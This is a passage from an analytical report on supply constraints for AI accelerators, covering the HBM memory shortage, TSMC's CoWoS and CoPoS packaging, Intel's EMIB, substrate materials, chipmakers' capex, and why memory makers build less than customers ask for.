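SK hynix has the money to fill its cleanrooms sooner. It expects to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, about half of its operating profit for the third quarter alone, and plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In December, Micron planned to spend about $20 billion on capex in the fiscal year ending August 2026. In March it raised that to more than $25 billion and expected to add over $10 billion the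 year after, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

Tom's Hardware reports that customers have offered to buy EUV machines for SK hynix and pay for production lines in advance. SK hynix can't use this money to open a cleanroom before February 2027. The money could help more after that, because SK hynix fills its cleanrooms slowly to limit its risk, and a customer who pays for tools takes on that risk.

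### When the shortage might end

Forecasts range from 2028 to the end of 2030:

| Forecast | Made in | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix: HBM tight through 2027 | October 2025 | AI demand growing faster than supply |
| Investors' worry: possible glut by 2028 | July 2026 | New fabs open just as AI spending slows |
| Counterpoint: high prices possible through 2028 | August 2026 | Newly approved fabs serve demand only from 2029 |
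| SK hynix: shortage through 2030 | August 2026 | Strong demand, with more memory built to order |

SK hynix moved its own date by three years in ten months, so another change would not be surprising. It also benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, argues that the next downturn will be mild because makers now build some memory to a particular customer's design (Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs* (2026)). This makes them less likely to produce memory nobody has ordered, but custom memory is harder to sell to anyone else if the customer cuts its order.

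There is less public evidence for a glut. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors were reconsidering whether record spending on data centres could end in oversupply. Partly because of that concern, SK hynix's shares had lost about half their value between the middle of the year and late October. But share prices reflect expected profits, and profits can fall well before memory is plentiful.

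Whether supply catches up depends on three growth rates: demand in bits, wafer output and bits per wafer. To keep pace with demand,

growth in bits per wafer = (1 + demand growth) ÷ (1 + wafer growth) − 1

SK hynix cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that DRAM demand will grow 19% a year to 2030. The last column below shows a more pessimistic case of 10%. Clark Tseng of the trade association SEMI forecast in February that world DRAM capacity would grow 4.8% a year, to about 2 million wafers a month in 2030 (SemiWiki (2026)).

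| Annual wafer growth | Bits per wafer needed if demand grows 19% | If demand grows 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (SEMI, world) | +13.5% a year | +5% a year |
| 10% (Bank of America's ceiling for Korea) | +8% a year | No change |
| 16% (SK hynix's plan for itself) | +2.5% a year | −5% a year |

At SEMI's and Omdia's rates, the shortage would almost certainly last. Kim said in October that shrinking the circuits is becoming a less effective way to raise output. The shift to HBM that TrendForce expects during 2027 would also reduce the number of bits on the average wafer by about 6%. But at SK hynix's planned rate and 10% demand growth, a glut would follow within a few years.

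SEMI's forecast is probably too low. It implies that world capacity will grow by about 350,000 to 420,000 wafers a month by 2030, but SK hynix alone has since announced plans for 450,000. Most of SK hynix's increase comes after 2028, however. It seems likely to add about 80,000 by then, or about 5% of world capacity, and P5 will have barely started. New fabs are therefore unlikely to cause a glut by 2028 unless demand also weakens, for example because the large American cloud companies cut their spending on data centres.

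Tool orders will be the earliest sign of how much supply is coming. SK hynix placed its first Yongin orders by July 2026 for wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, 15 to 17 months later. At that lead time, tools for wafers in mid-2028 must be ordered by about March 2027. If orders for Yongin still total only about 20,000 wafers a month of capacity by then, little new supply can arrive before the second half of 2028, and a shortage lasting to 2029 or beyond becomes more likely. Orders for 100,000 or more would support the view of investors who fear a glut.

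Borecraft reported in May that suppliers' inventories had fallen from about 17 weeks of sales to four. If they climb back above ten weeks before the new tools are running, customers must be buying less. Memory makers could then supply more HBM from their existing DRAM lines, and a funder would have little reason to pay for another fab.

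## Expanding advanced packaging

Packaging capacity has grown much faster than logic or memory capacity. Press and analysts estimated that TSMC was on course to end 2026 with about nine times the CoWoS capacity it had three years earlier, and customers still wanted more.

### From interposer to finished package

Packaging comes last, so a mistake wastes expensive parts. TSMC limits the risk by making the interposer before it attaches any chips, an order that TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls "chip-last". If an interposer is faulty, TSMC can avoid attaching chips to it.

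The original kind of interposer is a large piece of silicon. TSMC makes copper TSVs in a blank wafer, as in HBM, and adds a few layers of horizontal wiring on top.

Machines place tested logic dies and finished HBM stacks on the interposers, which are still part of the wafer. Heat then melts thousands of tiny solder balls, called microbumps, under each chip to form the connections. Resin fills the gaps under the chips, and a moulded layer holds everything in place.

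Next, TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, adds larger solder bumps and cuts the wafer into interposers, each with its full set of chips. TSMC or an OSAT solders each interposer to a substrate, fits a metal lid or stiffening ring and tests the finished package. The whole process takes perhaps two months.

TSMC's *CoWoS* describes three variants, which differ in the interposer:

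| Variant | Interposer | Largest size | In volume production since |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon | 3.3 reticles | 2012 |
| CoWoS-R | Polymer with copper wiring | Suitable above 3.3 reticles | 2023 |
| CoWoS-L | Small silicon bridges set in moulded resin, with coarser wiring around them | 3.5 reticles at first, 5.5 in 2026 | 2024 |

One reticle here is the area of a full lithography exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC has to print a silicon interposer larger than that in several exposures and join the patterns exactly. CoWoS-L avoids most of this work because it uses fine silicon wiring only where two chips meet.

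Blackwell and Rubin both need CoWoS-L, and a line set up for CoWoS-S can't necessarily make CoWoS-L. In 2024, TechPowerUp relayed a TrendForce report that Amkor and Intel were concentrating on CoWoS-S for Nvidia's older H-series GPUs. Estimates of total CoWoS capacity may therefore overstate how much is available for the newest accelerators.

### Why the machines and buildings are simpler

The features on an interposer are very large by the standards of a logic fab. *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite of 3D-IC Testcases* (2026) assumes that connections are about 45 micrometres apart on a CoWoS-style interposer and 110 on an ordinary organic substrate. The wires in CoWoS-R are at least 2 micrometres wide, more than 100 times the width of the finest wires on an N3 chip. The bridges in CoWoS-L have wires less than a micrometre wide, but old machines can easily make those too. TSMC often makes silicon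 interposers on a 65-nanometre process, which dates from the mid-2000s, according to AnandTech's *3DFabric*.

Packaging plants don't have to wait for EUV machines, and they have fewer process steps than a logic fab. A speck of dust that would ruin an N3 transistor does no harm to a wire 2 micrometres wide, so the building can have simpler air filtering. Its floor can also be less rigid.

The difficult part is keeping a large package flat. Silicon, resin and the organic substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so the package bends, which can crack a chip or pull its bumps out of line. TSMC seems to have this under control at current sizes. TrendForce reports that Jun He, TSMC's vice-president for advanced packaging, said in August that yields on 5.5-reticle CoWoS were consistently above 98% and as high as 99% for some products.

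If a package contains 12 chips and any failed placement ruins it, a 98% yield requires each placement to succeed about 99.8% of the time. At the same success rate, a package with 30 chips would have a yield of about 95%. Better yield can add little output, so more output has to come from more production lines.

### How much capacity TSMC has

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures below are estimates from analysts, suppliers or the press. Those for 2023 to 2025 come from *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Nenni wrote at the end of 2024, so the 2025 figure was a forecast. The 2026 range is from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The figures for later years are reported plans from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage*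 (2026).

| End of year | Wafers a month | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2027 (plan) | 200,000 or more | 1.5 times |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | 1.3 times |

*Increases use the middle of each range.*

Later reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 70,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The plan for 2028 may also be too low. Toolmakers quoted in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) regarded 200,000 wafers a month as the minimum for 2027, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year.

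Two other figures support the estimates. Investors expect TSMC to process about 1.3 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). That averages 108,000 a month in 2026 and 167,000 in 2027, about what we would expect if capacity rose steadily between the year-end estimates. TSMC said in May that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At exactly 80%, capacity would rise 19-fold, so 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022, which fits the estimate for 2023.

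### Why most forecasts for 2026 were too low

| Forecast made | Wafers a month expected by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 140,000–150,000 |
| December 2024 | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | 88,000 |
| March 2026 | 125,000 |
| July 2026 | More than 130,000 |

TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cites a Taiwanese newspaper for the December 2024 forecast. If TSMC ends 2026 at 130,000, it will have beaten that forecast by 44%. DIGITIMES made the June 2025 forecast, and Zeng (2026) gave 125,000 as TSMC's raised target. The October 2024 forecast, which TechPowerUp reposted from the Taiwanese site MoneyDJ, is the exception and now looks slightly too high.

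The low forecasts underestimated demand. DIGITIMES expected US export restrictions to cut accelerator sales to China sharply, and thought a CoWoS shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely. Demand turned out much stronger, and within two years TSMC had added about 40,000 wafers a month more capacity than forecasters had expected. According to Eastmoney, TSMC had planned for 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, so it exceeded its own plan by about 18%.

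No logic or memory maker has exceeded its plans by as much in so short a time. But we can't calculate a supply elasticity from the difference, because TSMC hasn't said how much extra it spent.

Supply was still short in the autumn. In June, TrendForce cited investors who expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. In September, Chen still described CoWoS as in short supply. A month later, TSMC was considering raising prices by up to 20%, according to unconfirmed reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC would be less likely to consider this if the shortage were nearly over.

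### How TSMC expanded so quickly

TSMC saved time by buying an existing factory. In August 2024, it agreed to pay NT$17.14 billion (about $530 million) for a plant in Tainan from Innolux, a display-panel maker. Display factories already have large cleanrooms, which are good enough for packaging but not for N3. TSMC planned to start small-scale production there by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase.

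The Tainan plant, which TSMC calls AP8, has room for an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. The building therefore cost only about $11,000 to $13,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, excluding tools. Supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce expected TSMC to use part of the space for other kinds of packaging, so the cost of the CoWoS space is uncertain.

Building a packaging plant from scratch is slower, but still faster than building a logic fab. TSMC began building its Chiayi plant in May 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year* lists Chiayi and AP8 as the main sources of new CoWoS capacity in 2026, so Chiayi needed at most about two and a half years from the start of construction to significant output. TSMC was also adding space in Zhunan and Taichung, and by July 2026 crews were working round the clock at nearly all its new sites.

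Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months from order to shipment, Chen reports, a shorter wait than for EUV machines. The supply of packaging tools also looks more flexible. In July 2026, toolmakers worried that TSMC's delay in dividing up its 2027 orders would lead to a price war, which suggests that several of them could do the same work. They also feared that they could not deliver on time if the orders came too late.

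A funder could help by guaranteeing orders early. If a manufacturer with a finished building ordered tools in December 2026, they would ship between July and September 2027. If installing and testing the tools takes three months and the first wafers take two, the extra packages would appear between December 2027 and February 2028. Without a finished building, they would take at least a year longer.

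### Overflow to other companies

TrendForce reported in June that OSATs would add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, taking the industry's total close to 200,000. That total may count some packages twice. When TSMC attaches the chips to the interposer and ASE mounts the interposer on the substrate, one package uses capacity at both companies. An OSAT adds a whole package to the industry's output only if it can do both stages or if the second stage was limiting TSMC.

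ASE is making the largest known investment. Its subsidiary SPIL has spent NT$200 billion (more than $6 billion) over the past two years and in August 2026 broke ground on a nearly NT$100 billion CoWoS plant in Douliu, according to TrendForce's *ASE’s SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). The first phase should open in 2028, about 1.5 to 2.5 years after groundbreaking.

AsiaAI.FYI reports that Amkor and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips on older processes, are also getting work that TSMC can't handle. UMC's older production lines are well suited to making interposers. Amkor adds less capacity than it appears to, because Intel has hired it to do EMIB packaging at Amkor's plant in Songdo, South Korea. Amkor may have to divide its engineers and floor space between EMIB and the work from TSMC.

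### What a unit of capacity costs

TrendForce says packaging needs less capex per unit of capacity than logic, but gives no amounts. TSMC's budget allows a rough estimate. In January 2026, the company said 10% to 20% of that year's capex would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items, and 70% to 80% to advanced processes. It later raised the budget to $60–64 billion.

Suppose the shares stayed the same and spending in 2026 pays for the capacity added in 2027. For CoWoS, that added capacity is about 70,000 wafers a month. For logic, suppose TSMC adds 63,000 wafers a month at N2, in line with its planned growth, and 25,000 at one new N3 fab.

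| | Spending in 2026 | Added wafers a month | Cost per added monthly wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | $6–12 billion | 70,000 | $90,000–180,000 |
| Advanced logic | $43–50 billion | 88,000 | $490,000–560,000 |

On these assumptions, a unit of logic capacity costs about three to six times as much as a unit of packaging capacity. The packaging figure is probably too high because the budget line also covers testing and masks. The logic figure is too high as well, because some of the money is for fabs that will open after 2027.

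TrendForce's April report puts the price of a processed CoWoS wafer at about $10,000. Each wafer per month of capacity therefore brings in about $120,000 a year, roughly what it cost to build. TSMC takes much less risk by building too much packaging capacity than by building an extra logic fab, which probably explains part of why packaging has expanded so quickly.

A 20% price rise would add $2,000 per wafer, or $200 per accelerator if each wafer holds ten, which is too little to discourage buyers.

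### Larger packages use up the new capacity

As accelerators get larger, each wafer holds fewer of them. The usual formula for dies per wafer is unreliable when only a few fit, so the table below shows how many whole squares fit inside a 300-millimetre wafer with a 3-millimetre unused edge. The lower number in each range applies if all cuts run straight across the wafer.

| Interposer size | Area | Side of the square | Packages per wafer |
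|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,831 mm² | 53 mm | 16–17 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 mm² | 69 mm | 9–10 |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,151 mm² | 90 mm | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 110 mm | 2–3 |

Real interposers are not exactly square, so the true numbers will differ slightly, but the figure for 5.5 reticles agrees with a separate estimate. Tom's Hardware cites Bernstein analysts who think CoWoS costs $900 to $1,000 for an accelerator like Rubin. If a wafer costs $10,000, that implies 10 or 11 packages per wafer.

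TSMC expects package sizes to keep rising. It was making 5.5-reticle packages in 2026 and planned 9.5 reticles for 2027 and 14 for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The next table shows what would happen if TSMC moved all its capacity to each size in turn, though in practice it will make a mixture of sizes.

| Capacity and size | Packages a month | Total interposer area |
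|---|---|---|
| 130,000 wafers, 3.3 reticles | 2.1 million | 6.9 million reticles |
| 200,000 wafers, 5.5 reticles | 2.0 million | 11.0 million reticles |
| 260,000 wafers, 9.5 reticles | 1.3 million | 12.4 million reticles |

From the first row to the second, capacity rises by 54% but the number of packages falls slightly. Each package holds more silicon, so the computing power TSMC can package still grows. From the second row to the third, capacity rises by 30% but total area by only 12%, because larger squares leave more of a round wafer unused. Multiplying the number of wafers in 2028 by the packages per wafer in 2026 would therefore give twice as many accelerators as TSMC could make.

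These plans would also bring packaging capacity close to the most that the supply of logic dies can support. With two compute dies in each package, 200,000 packaging wafers a month at 5.5 reticles would need about 4 million good dies, or 80,000 to 160,000 N3 wafers depending on yield. Zeng put TSMC's target for N3 capacity at 165,000 wafers a month, some of which are needed for phones, central processors and networking chips. By the end of 2027, paying for still more packaging might therefore add few accelerators.

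### Substrates and glass cloth

A larger interposer also needs a larger substrate. TSMC expects a 9.5-reticle package to sit on a substrate of 120 by 150 millimetres, nearly three times the area of one measuring 80 by 80. Makers cut substrates from rectangular panels, often about 510 by 515 millimetres. A panel that size has room for 36 of the smaller substrates but only 12 of the larger ones. Larger substrates also tend to have lower manufacturing yields, as larger dies do.

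The core of a substrate is cloth woven from glass fibre and soaked in resin. Large packages need glass that expands very little when heated, because ordinary glass cloth would let the substrate bend. Nittobo, a Japanese company, makes most of the preferred type, T-glass. Phone processors also use it, and by early 2026 Apple was reportedly among the companies competing for supplies.

To make more, Nittobo has to build furnaces and equipment for drawing the glass into very fine fibres, which takes about two years. In 2025 it announced an expansion in Fukushima that should start production in about 2027. Glassmakers in Taiwan and China offer alternatives, but substrate makers and their customers have to test any new cloth before using it in an accelerator. The thin insulating film between a substrate's wiring layers is another possible bottleneck, because one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes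 nearly all of it.

The number of accelerators lost to these shortages in 2026 is hard to estimate because suppliers publish little about their capacity for the largest substrates. The materials are a small part of an accelerator's price, so a funder could afford to pay in advance for new furnaces and substrate lines. If CoWoS capacity doubles and the supply of large substrates does not, finished interposers will sit unused until more substrates are available.

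### Intel's EMIB

Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring chips. *Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry* reports that, because the bridges are small, they use about 90% of the wafer they come from, compared with as little as 60% for interposers above 8 reticles. Its author, Gardner, runs Intel's packaging business, but his interposer figure is believable because five 9.5-reticle squares cover 58% of a wafer.

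Intel has produced ordinary EMIB since 2017, but its bridges block the direct path for power from below. The newer EMIB-T has TSVs through the bridges, which lets it supply enough power for HBM4. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that Intel started making its first batches of EMIB-T packages for a customer in late 2026. The packages are about 120 millimetres square, contain more than 20 bridges and can use HBM from all three major suppliers. Intel plans to increase production in 2027. It has not named the customer or disclosed the yield.

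| Customer | Reported plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | EMIB for future Azure chips | Public agreement, November 2026 |
| Google | EMIB-T for its next TPU, called Humufish | Press report, July 2026 |
| Amazon | EMIB for its Trainium accelerators | Reported talks |
| Nvidia | About a quarter of packaging for its future Feynman GPU | Press report |

*Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Microsoft was the first company to commit publicly to using Intel's EMIB packaging. The agreement doesn't specify a version of EMIB or a chip. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) is the source of the report about Google, and Tom's Hardware reports Amazon's and Nvidia's plans.

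Bernstein estimates that EMIB costs only a few hundred dollars per chip, or perhaps $600 to $800 less than CoWoS. Poor yield could cancel that saving. An analyst cited in Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* put EMIB's yield at 90%. If each failure destroys the $9,200 or so of memory in a Rubin, a 90% yield wastes about $1,020 of memory for every good package, while TSMC's 98% wastes about $190. The difference may be smaller, because some of Intel's failures probably happen in the substrate before Intel attaches any chips.

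Intel has room to package more chips. It opened an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico in 2024, and a new complex in Penang, Malaysia, was 99% complete in the spring of 2026. Customers can also send chips made by TSMC to Intel for packaging. Gardner said in 2025 that Intel was already producing packages that customers had first designed for CoWoS. Moving a design still takes engineering work and new tests, so a company that starts in December 2026 would probably not get volume output before 2028.

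EMIB makes the substrate problem worse. It avoids the interposer but needs large, complicated substrates with embedded bridges, so it competes with CoWoS for the same glass cloth. A funder who wants more EMIB packages should pay for substrates as well as assembly lines.

### TSMC's square panels

TSMC's own answer to wasted wafer area is CoPoS, or chip-on-panel-on-substrate, which replaces the round wafer with a square panel. A panel 310 millimetres on each side, for example, has only 36% more area than a 300-millimetre wafer but holds nine interposers of 9.5 reticles each, compared with five on the wafer. If a machine processed a panel as quickly as it now processes a wafer, it would produce 80% more packages.

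TSMC set up a development line for CoPoS in 2025 and aims to begin pilot production in mid-2027. TrendForce expects full production between 2028 and 2029, mainly in Chiayi and Arizona, with Nvidia's Feynman as the first product. In June, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was speeding up the work.

Many wafer machines can't handle square panels, so TSMC needs new equipment and has to show that the panels stay flat. Glass is one candidate material because it is cheap and stiff, but *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) reports that glass interposers warp about ten times as much as silicon ones, which makes them impractical above a certain size. More money could pay for extra pilot lines and trials of several materials at once, but it is unlikely to produce many accelerators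 before 2028. Until then, buyers will depend on CoWoS and EMIB.

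## Why chipmakers build less than their customers ask for

TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron could all afford to build more than they are building. Shortages of construction workers and EUV machines limit what they can add before 2029. For later years, they decide how much to invest, and they have reasons to build less than their customers request.

### The producers already have the money

TSMC's cash and securities rose from $110 billion to $126 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even after $13.8 billion of capex. According to 张's call transcript, capex used less than half of the cash the business generated that quarter. On the call, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to about 44%, but kept its capex plan at $60–64 billion.

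TSMC's decision to keep its plan unchanged is weak evidence of reluctance. With less than three months of the year left, it could not have bought many more tools, and it had already raised the plan in July from $52–56 billion. Its 2027 budget will be better evidence. TSMC said in October that it was too early to give one, but analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected $75 billion on average, and UBS expected $90 billion.

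The memory makers have even more money relative to their plans. SK hynix had 114.5 trillion won ($86 billion) in cash at the end of September, or $74 billion after subtracting its debts, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* attributes some of this cash to proceeds from Kioxia, a Japanese flash-memory maker in which SK hynix had invested, and to a share listing on Nasdaq in July.

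The table compares one quarter's income with a year's capex. SK hynix's profit is from *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), and Samsung's is from *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026). Samsung's capex is from *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026), and its dividend is from *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (EconoTimes, 2026). Micron's income is from *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), and its capex is the forecast that S&P Global (2026) reported in June.

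| Company | Operating profit, latest quarter | Capex for 2026 | Payments to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $27 billion | $60–64 billion | About $5 billion a quarter |
| SK hynix | $63 billion | At least $30 billion | About $75 billion for 2026 |
| Samsung, chips only | $80 billion | $57 billion | $22 billion dividend for the whole company |
| Micron | $44 billion (cash from operations) | About $27 billion | All excess cash, from December 2026 |

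*Micron's figures are for its fiscal quarter and year, which ended on 3 September.*

Each memory maker earned more in one quarter than it planned to invest in the whole year. In June, Micron (2026) told analysts that it would keep enough cash to invest "through all seasons". It plans to return the rest to shareholders, mainly through share buybacks, starting on 9 December, the second anniversary of its subsidy agreement with the US government. A company returning this much cash has already funded every project it wants to build. Most of any extra money given to it without conditions would probably go to shareholders too.

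### What an idle fab costs

A fab approved in December 2026 would start production between late 2028 and late 2029, according to a rule of thumb from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei. Its owner then needs several more years of good sales to recover the investment. In July, Wei told analysts that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way. TSMC therefore has to decide whether to build fabs whose cost it would still be recovering after the period his forecast covers.

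A hypothetical fab costs $12.5 billion, including $10 billion for tools, and can make 25,000 wafers a month. If each wafer sells for $20,000, a full fab brings in $6 billion of revenue a year. Materials cost $0.8 billion of that. The owner writes off the tools over five years, so it also has to cover $2 billion a year for them, plus $0.7 billion for the building, staff and power.

When the fab is full, it makes a profit of $2.5 billion a year. When it is empty, the owner saves only the $0.8 billion on materials and loses $2.7 billion a year. If each year is either full or empty, building makes sense when:

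chance of a full year > loss when empty ÷ (profit when full + loss when empty)

With these numbers, the owner needs the fab to be full at least 52% of the time. Real fabs can also be half full, and a cautious board would want better odds. A slump does the most harm in the first five years, because after that the owner has written off the tools and an idle fab costs much less.

When demand falls, memory makers face a different kind of loss, because they usually keep their lines running and the extra memory pushes down prices for all of them. They keep producing because materials are a small part of the cost.

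### Why customers' forecasts add up to too much

Chipmakers cannot estimate demand by adding up what customers request. When an analyst asked in July how TSMC plans its capacity, Wei said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He said chief executives have to be ambitious, so TSMC makes its own estimate.

Honest forecasts can together exceed total demand when companies compete for the same sales. Suppose three AI companies each expect to win half of a market that needs 10 million accelerators. Each orders 5 million, for a total of 15 million. At least one of them will have ordered too many, but TSMC can't tell which.

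Shortages also encourage buyers to ask for more than they need. A buyer who needs 100 units and expects to receive half of any order has a reason to order 200:

order = need ÷ share of the order that the buyer expects to receive

SK hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to 권 and 박. If it can supply 100 units, and customers order 200 because they expect to receive only 70% of what they request, they actually need 140. That would still be a serious shortage, but a company that built enough to fill every order would have 60 units of excess capacity.

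TSMC checks customers' forecasts against the data centres that will use the chips. In July, Wei said TSMC was looking at the data centres' locations, construction progress and number of racks to make sure its chips would not sit in storage. By October, TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power supplies at US sites, and said the results were good.

Chipmakers that discount their customers' forecasts can end up with too little capacity. Most outside forecasts of TSMC's packaging capacity for 2026 turned out too low because demand grew faster than expected. If TSMC had believed its most optimistic customers in 2023, it would have had more N3 capacity when they needed it.

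### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Memory makers recently went through a sharp fall in demand. During the pandemic, people bought more PCs and phones, and device makers stocked up on memory. When sales fell in 2022, device makers used up their stocks before ordering more. Quarterly DRAM revenue fell 62% in nine months, from about $25.6 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $9.7 billion in the first quarter of 2023, according to TrendForce's estimates.

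SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, and the company had a net loss of $5.8 billion. SK hynix cut its capex by more than half, Micron cut capex by about 40%, and work stopped at M15X and P5.

SK hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and made 7 trillion won in the same quarter a year later, according to Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. Profits recovered faster than the projects that makers had stopped during the slump, and M15X opened months behind its original schedule.

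The losses of 2023 were also small compared with the profits of 2026. SK hynix's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 11 times its loss for all of 2023, so it could easily survive a similar slump. But the next slump could cost much more, because the company will have far more expensive fabs to pay for.

TSMC stayed profitable through the slump but cut its investment. The 2025 capex figure below is from TSMC (2026), and the 2026 revenue figure is based on the company's latest guidance.

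| Year | Capex | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30.0 billion | $56.8 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | $75.9 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | $69.3 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122.4 billion | 33% |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (plan) | About $176 billion | 34–36% |

TSMC's capex did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025, although revenue was already well above its 2022 level in 2024. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (April 2026) puts capex at around 30% of revenue over the past three years, which is roughly right for 2024 and 2025 but too low for 2023. Since 2024, TSMC has in effect expanded in line with its sales, a cautious policy when customers want much faster growth.

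If TSMC had kept capex at its 2022 level in 2023 and 2024, it would have spent about $12 billion more. At the earlier estimate of $490,000 to $560,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, that would have paid for capacity of 22,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, or about one N3 fab. But revenue was falling in 2023, and TSMC might have spent the money on something else.

### Who gains from scarcity

Chipmakers may also build slowly because shortages are profitable. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter to early September, and SK hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter. Both margins would fall if memory became plentiful.

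How much a maker gains by holding back depends on its market share. An extra gigabyte brings in its selling price, but it also lowers the price of everything else the company sells. The formula that Irwin and Klenow used to estimate chip costs gives the net gain:

net revenue from extra output = price × (1 − market share ÷ price elasticity of demand)

The elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Irwin and Klenow used 1.8 for DRAM. Demand probably responds less to price in a shortage, so the last column uses 1.

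| Seller | Share of DRAM revenue | Net revenue at an elasticity of 1.8 | At an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% | 79% of the price | 62% |
| SK hynix | 29% | 84% | 71% |
| Micron | 21% | 88% | 79% |
| All three acting together | 87% | 52% | 13% |

Micron's margin implies that its memory costs about 13% of the selling price to make. At an elasticity of 1, each company would therefore gain a lot by making more on its own, but the three would gain nothing if they all made more. Memory from a new fab costs more than Micron's average, and prices may fall before the fab opens, so even a company acting alone might decide not to build. The formula also assumes that competitors don't respond. High prices and slow output growth are thus consistent with independent caution as well as with collusion.

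Consumers and businesses that bought products containing ordinary DRAM sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in federal court in California on 25 June 2026, Saleem reports. They want to represent everyone who bought such products during the price surge. They allege that the three companies coordinated their shift to HBM and used it as an excuse to cut production of older memory such as DDR3 and DDR4.

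The companies publicly attribute the shortage to demand growing faster than they can build. SK hynix blames long construction times and increasingly difficult manufacturing processes. These statements are not a formal answer to the complaint, and the allegations remain unproven. In lawsuits of this size, the two sides usually spend the first year arguing over whether the judge should dismiss the case, before either has to hand over much internal evidence.

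Earlier cases had mixed results. Samsung and Hynix, as SK hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. In 2018, buyers accused the same three companies of limiting supply together. A judge dismissed that case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022, because each company could have made similar decisions in its own interest. The new plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement, since copying a competitor is legal.

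Some of the companies' behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit well with a joint plan to keep ordinary memory scarce. SK hynix moved some capacity back from HBM to ordinary DRAM, and Samsung broke ground on a 46 trillion won HBM packaging plant that will open in 2028. Several commentators, including Castellano (2026) in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, fear that too much capacity will arrive around then.

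TSMC gains less from scarcity because it charges less than customers would pay. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, has ruled out a four- or fivefold price increase, so TSMC could probably sell extra wafers at current prices. Long shortages also push its customers towards Intel and Samsung. In October, Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

### What different kinds of money change

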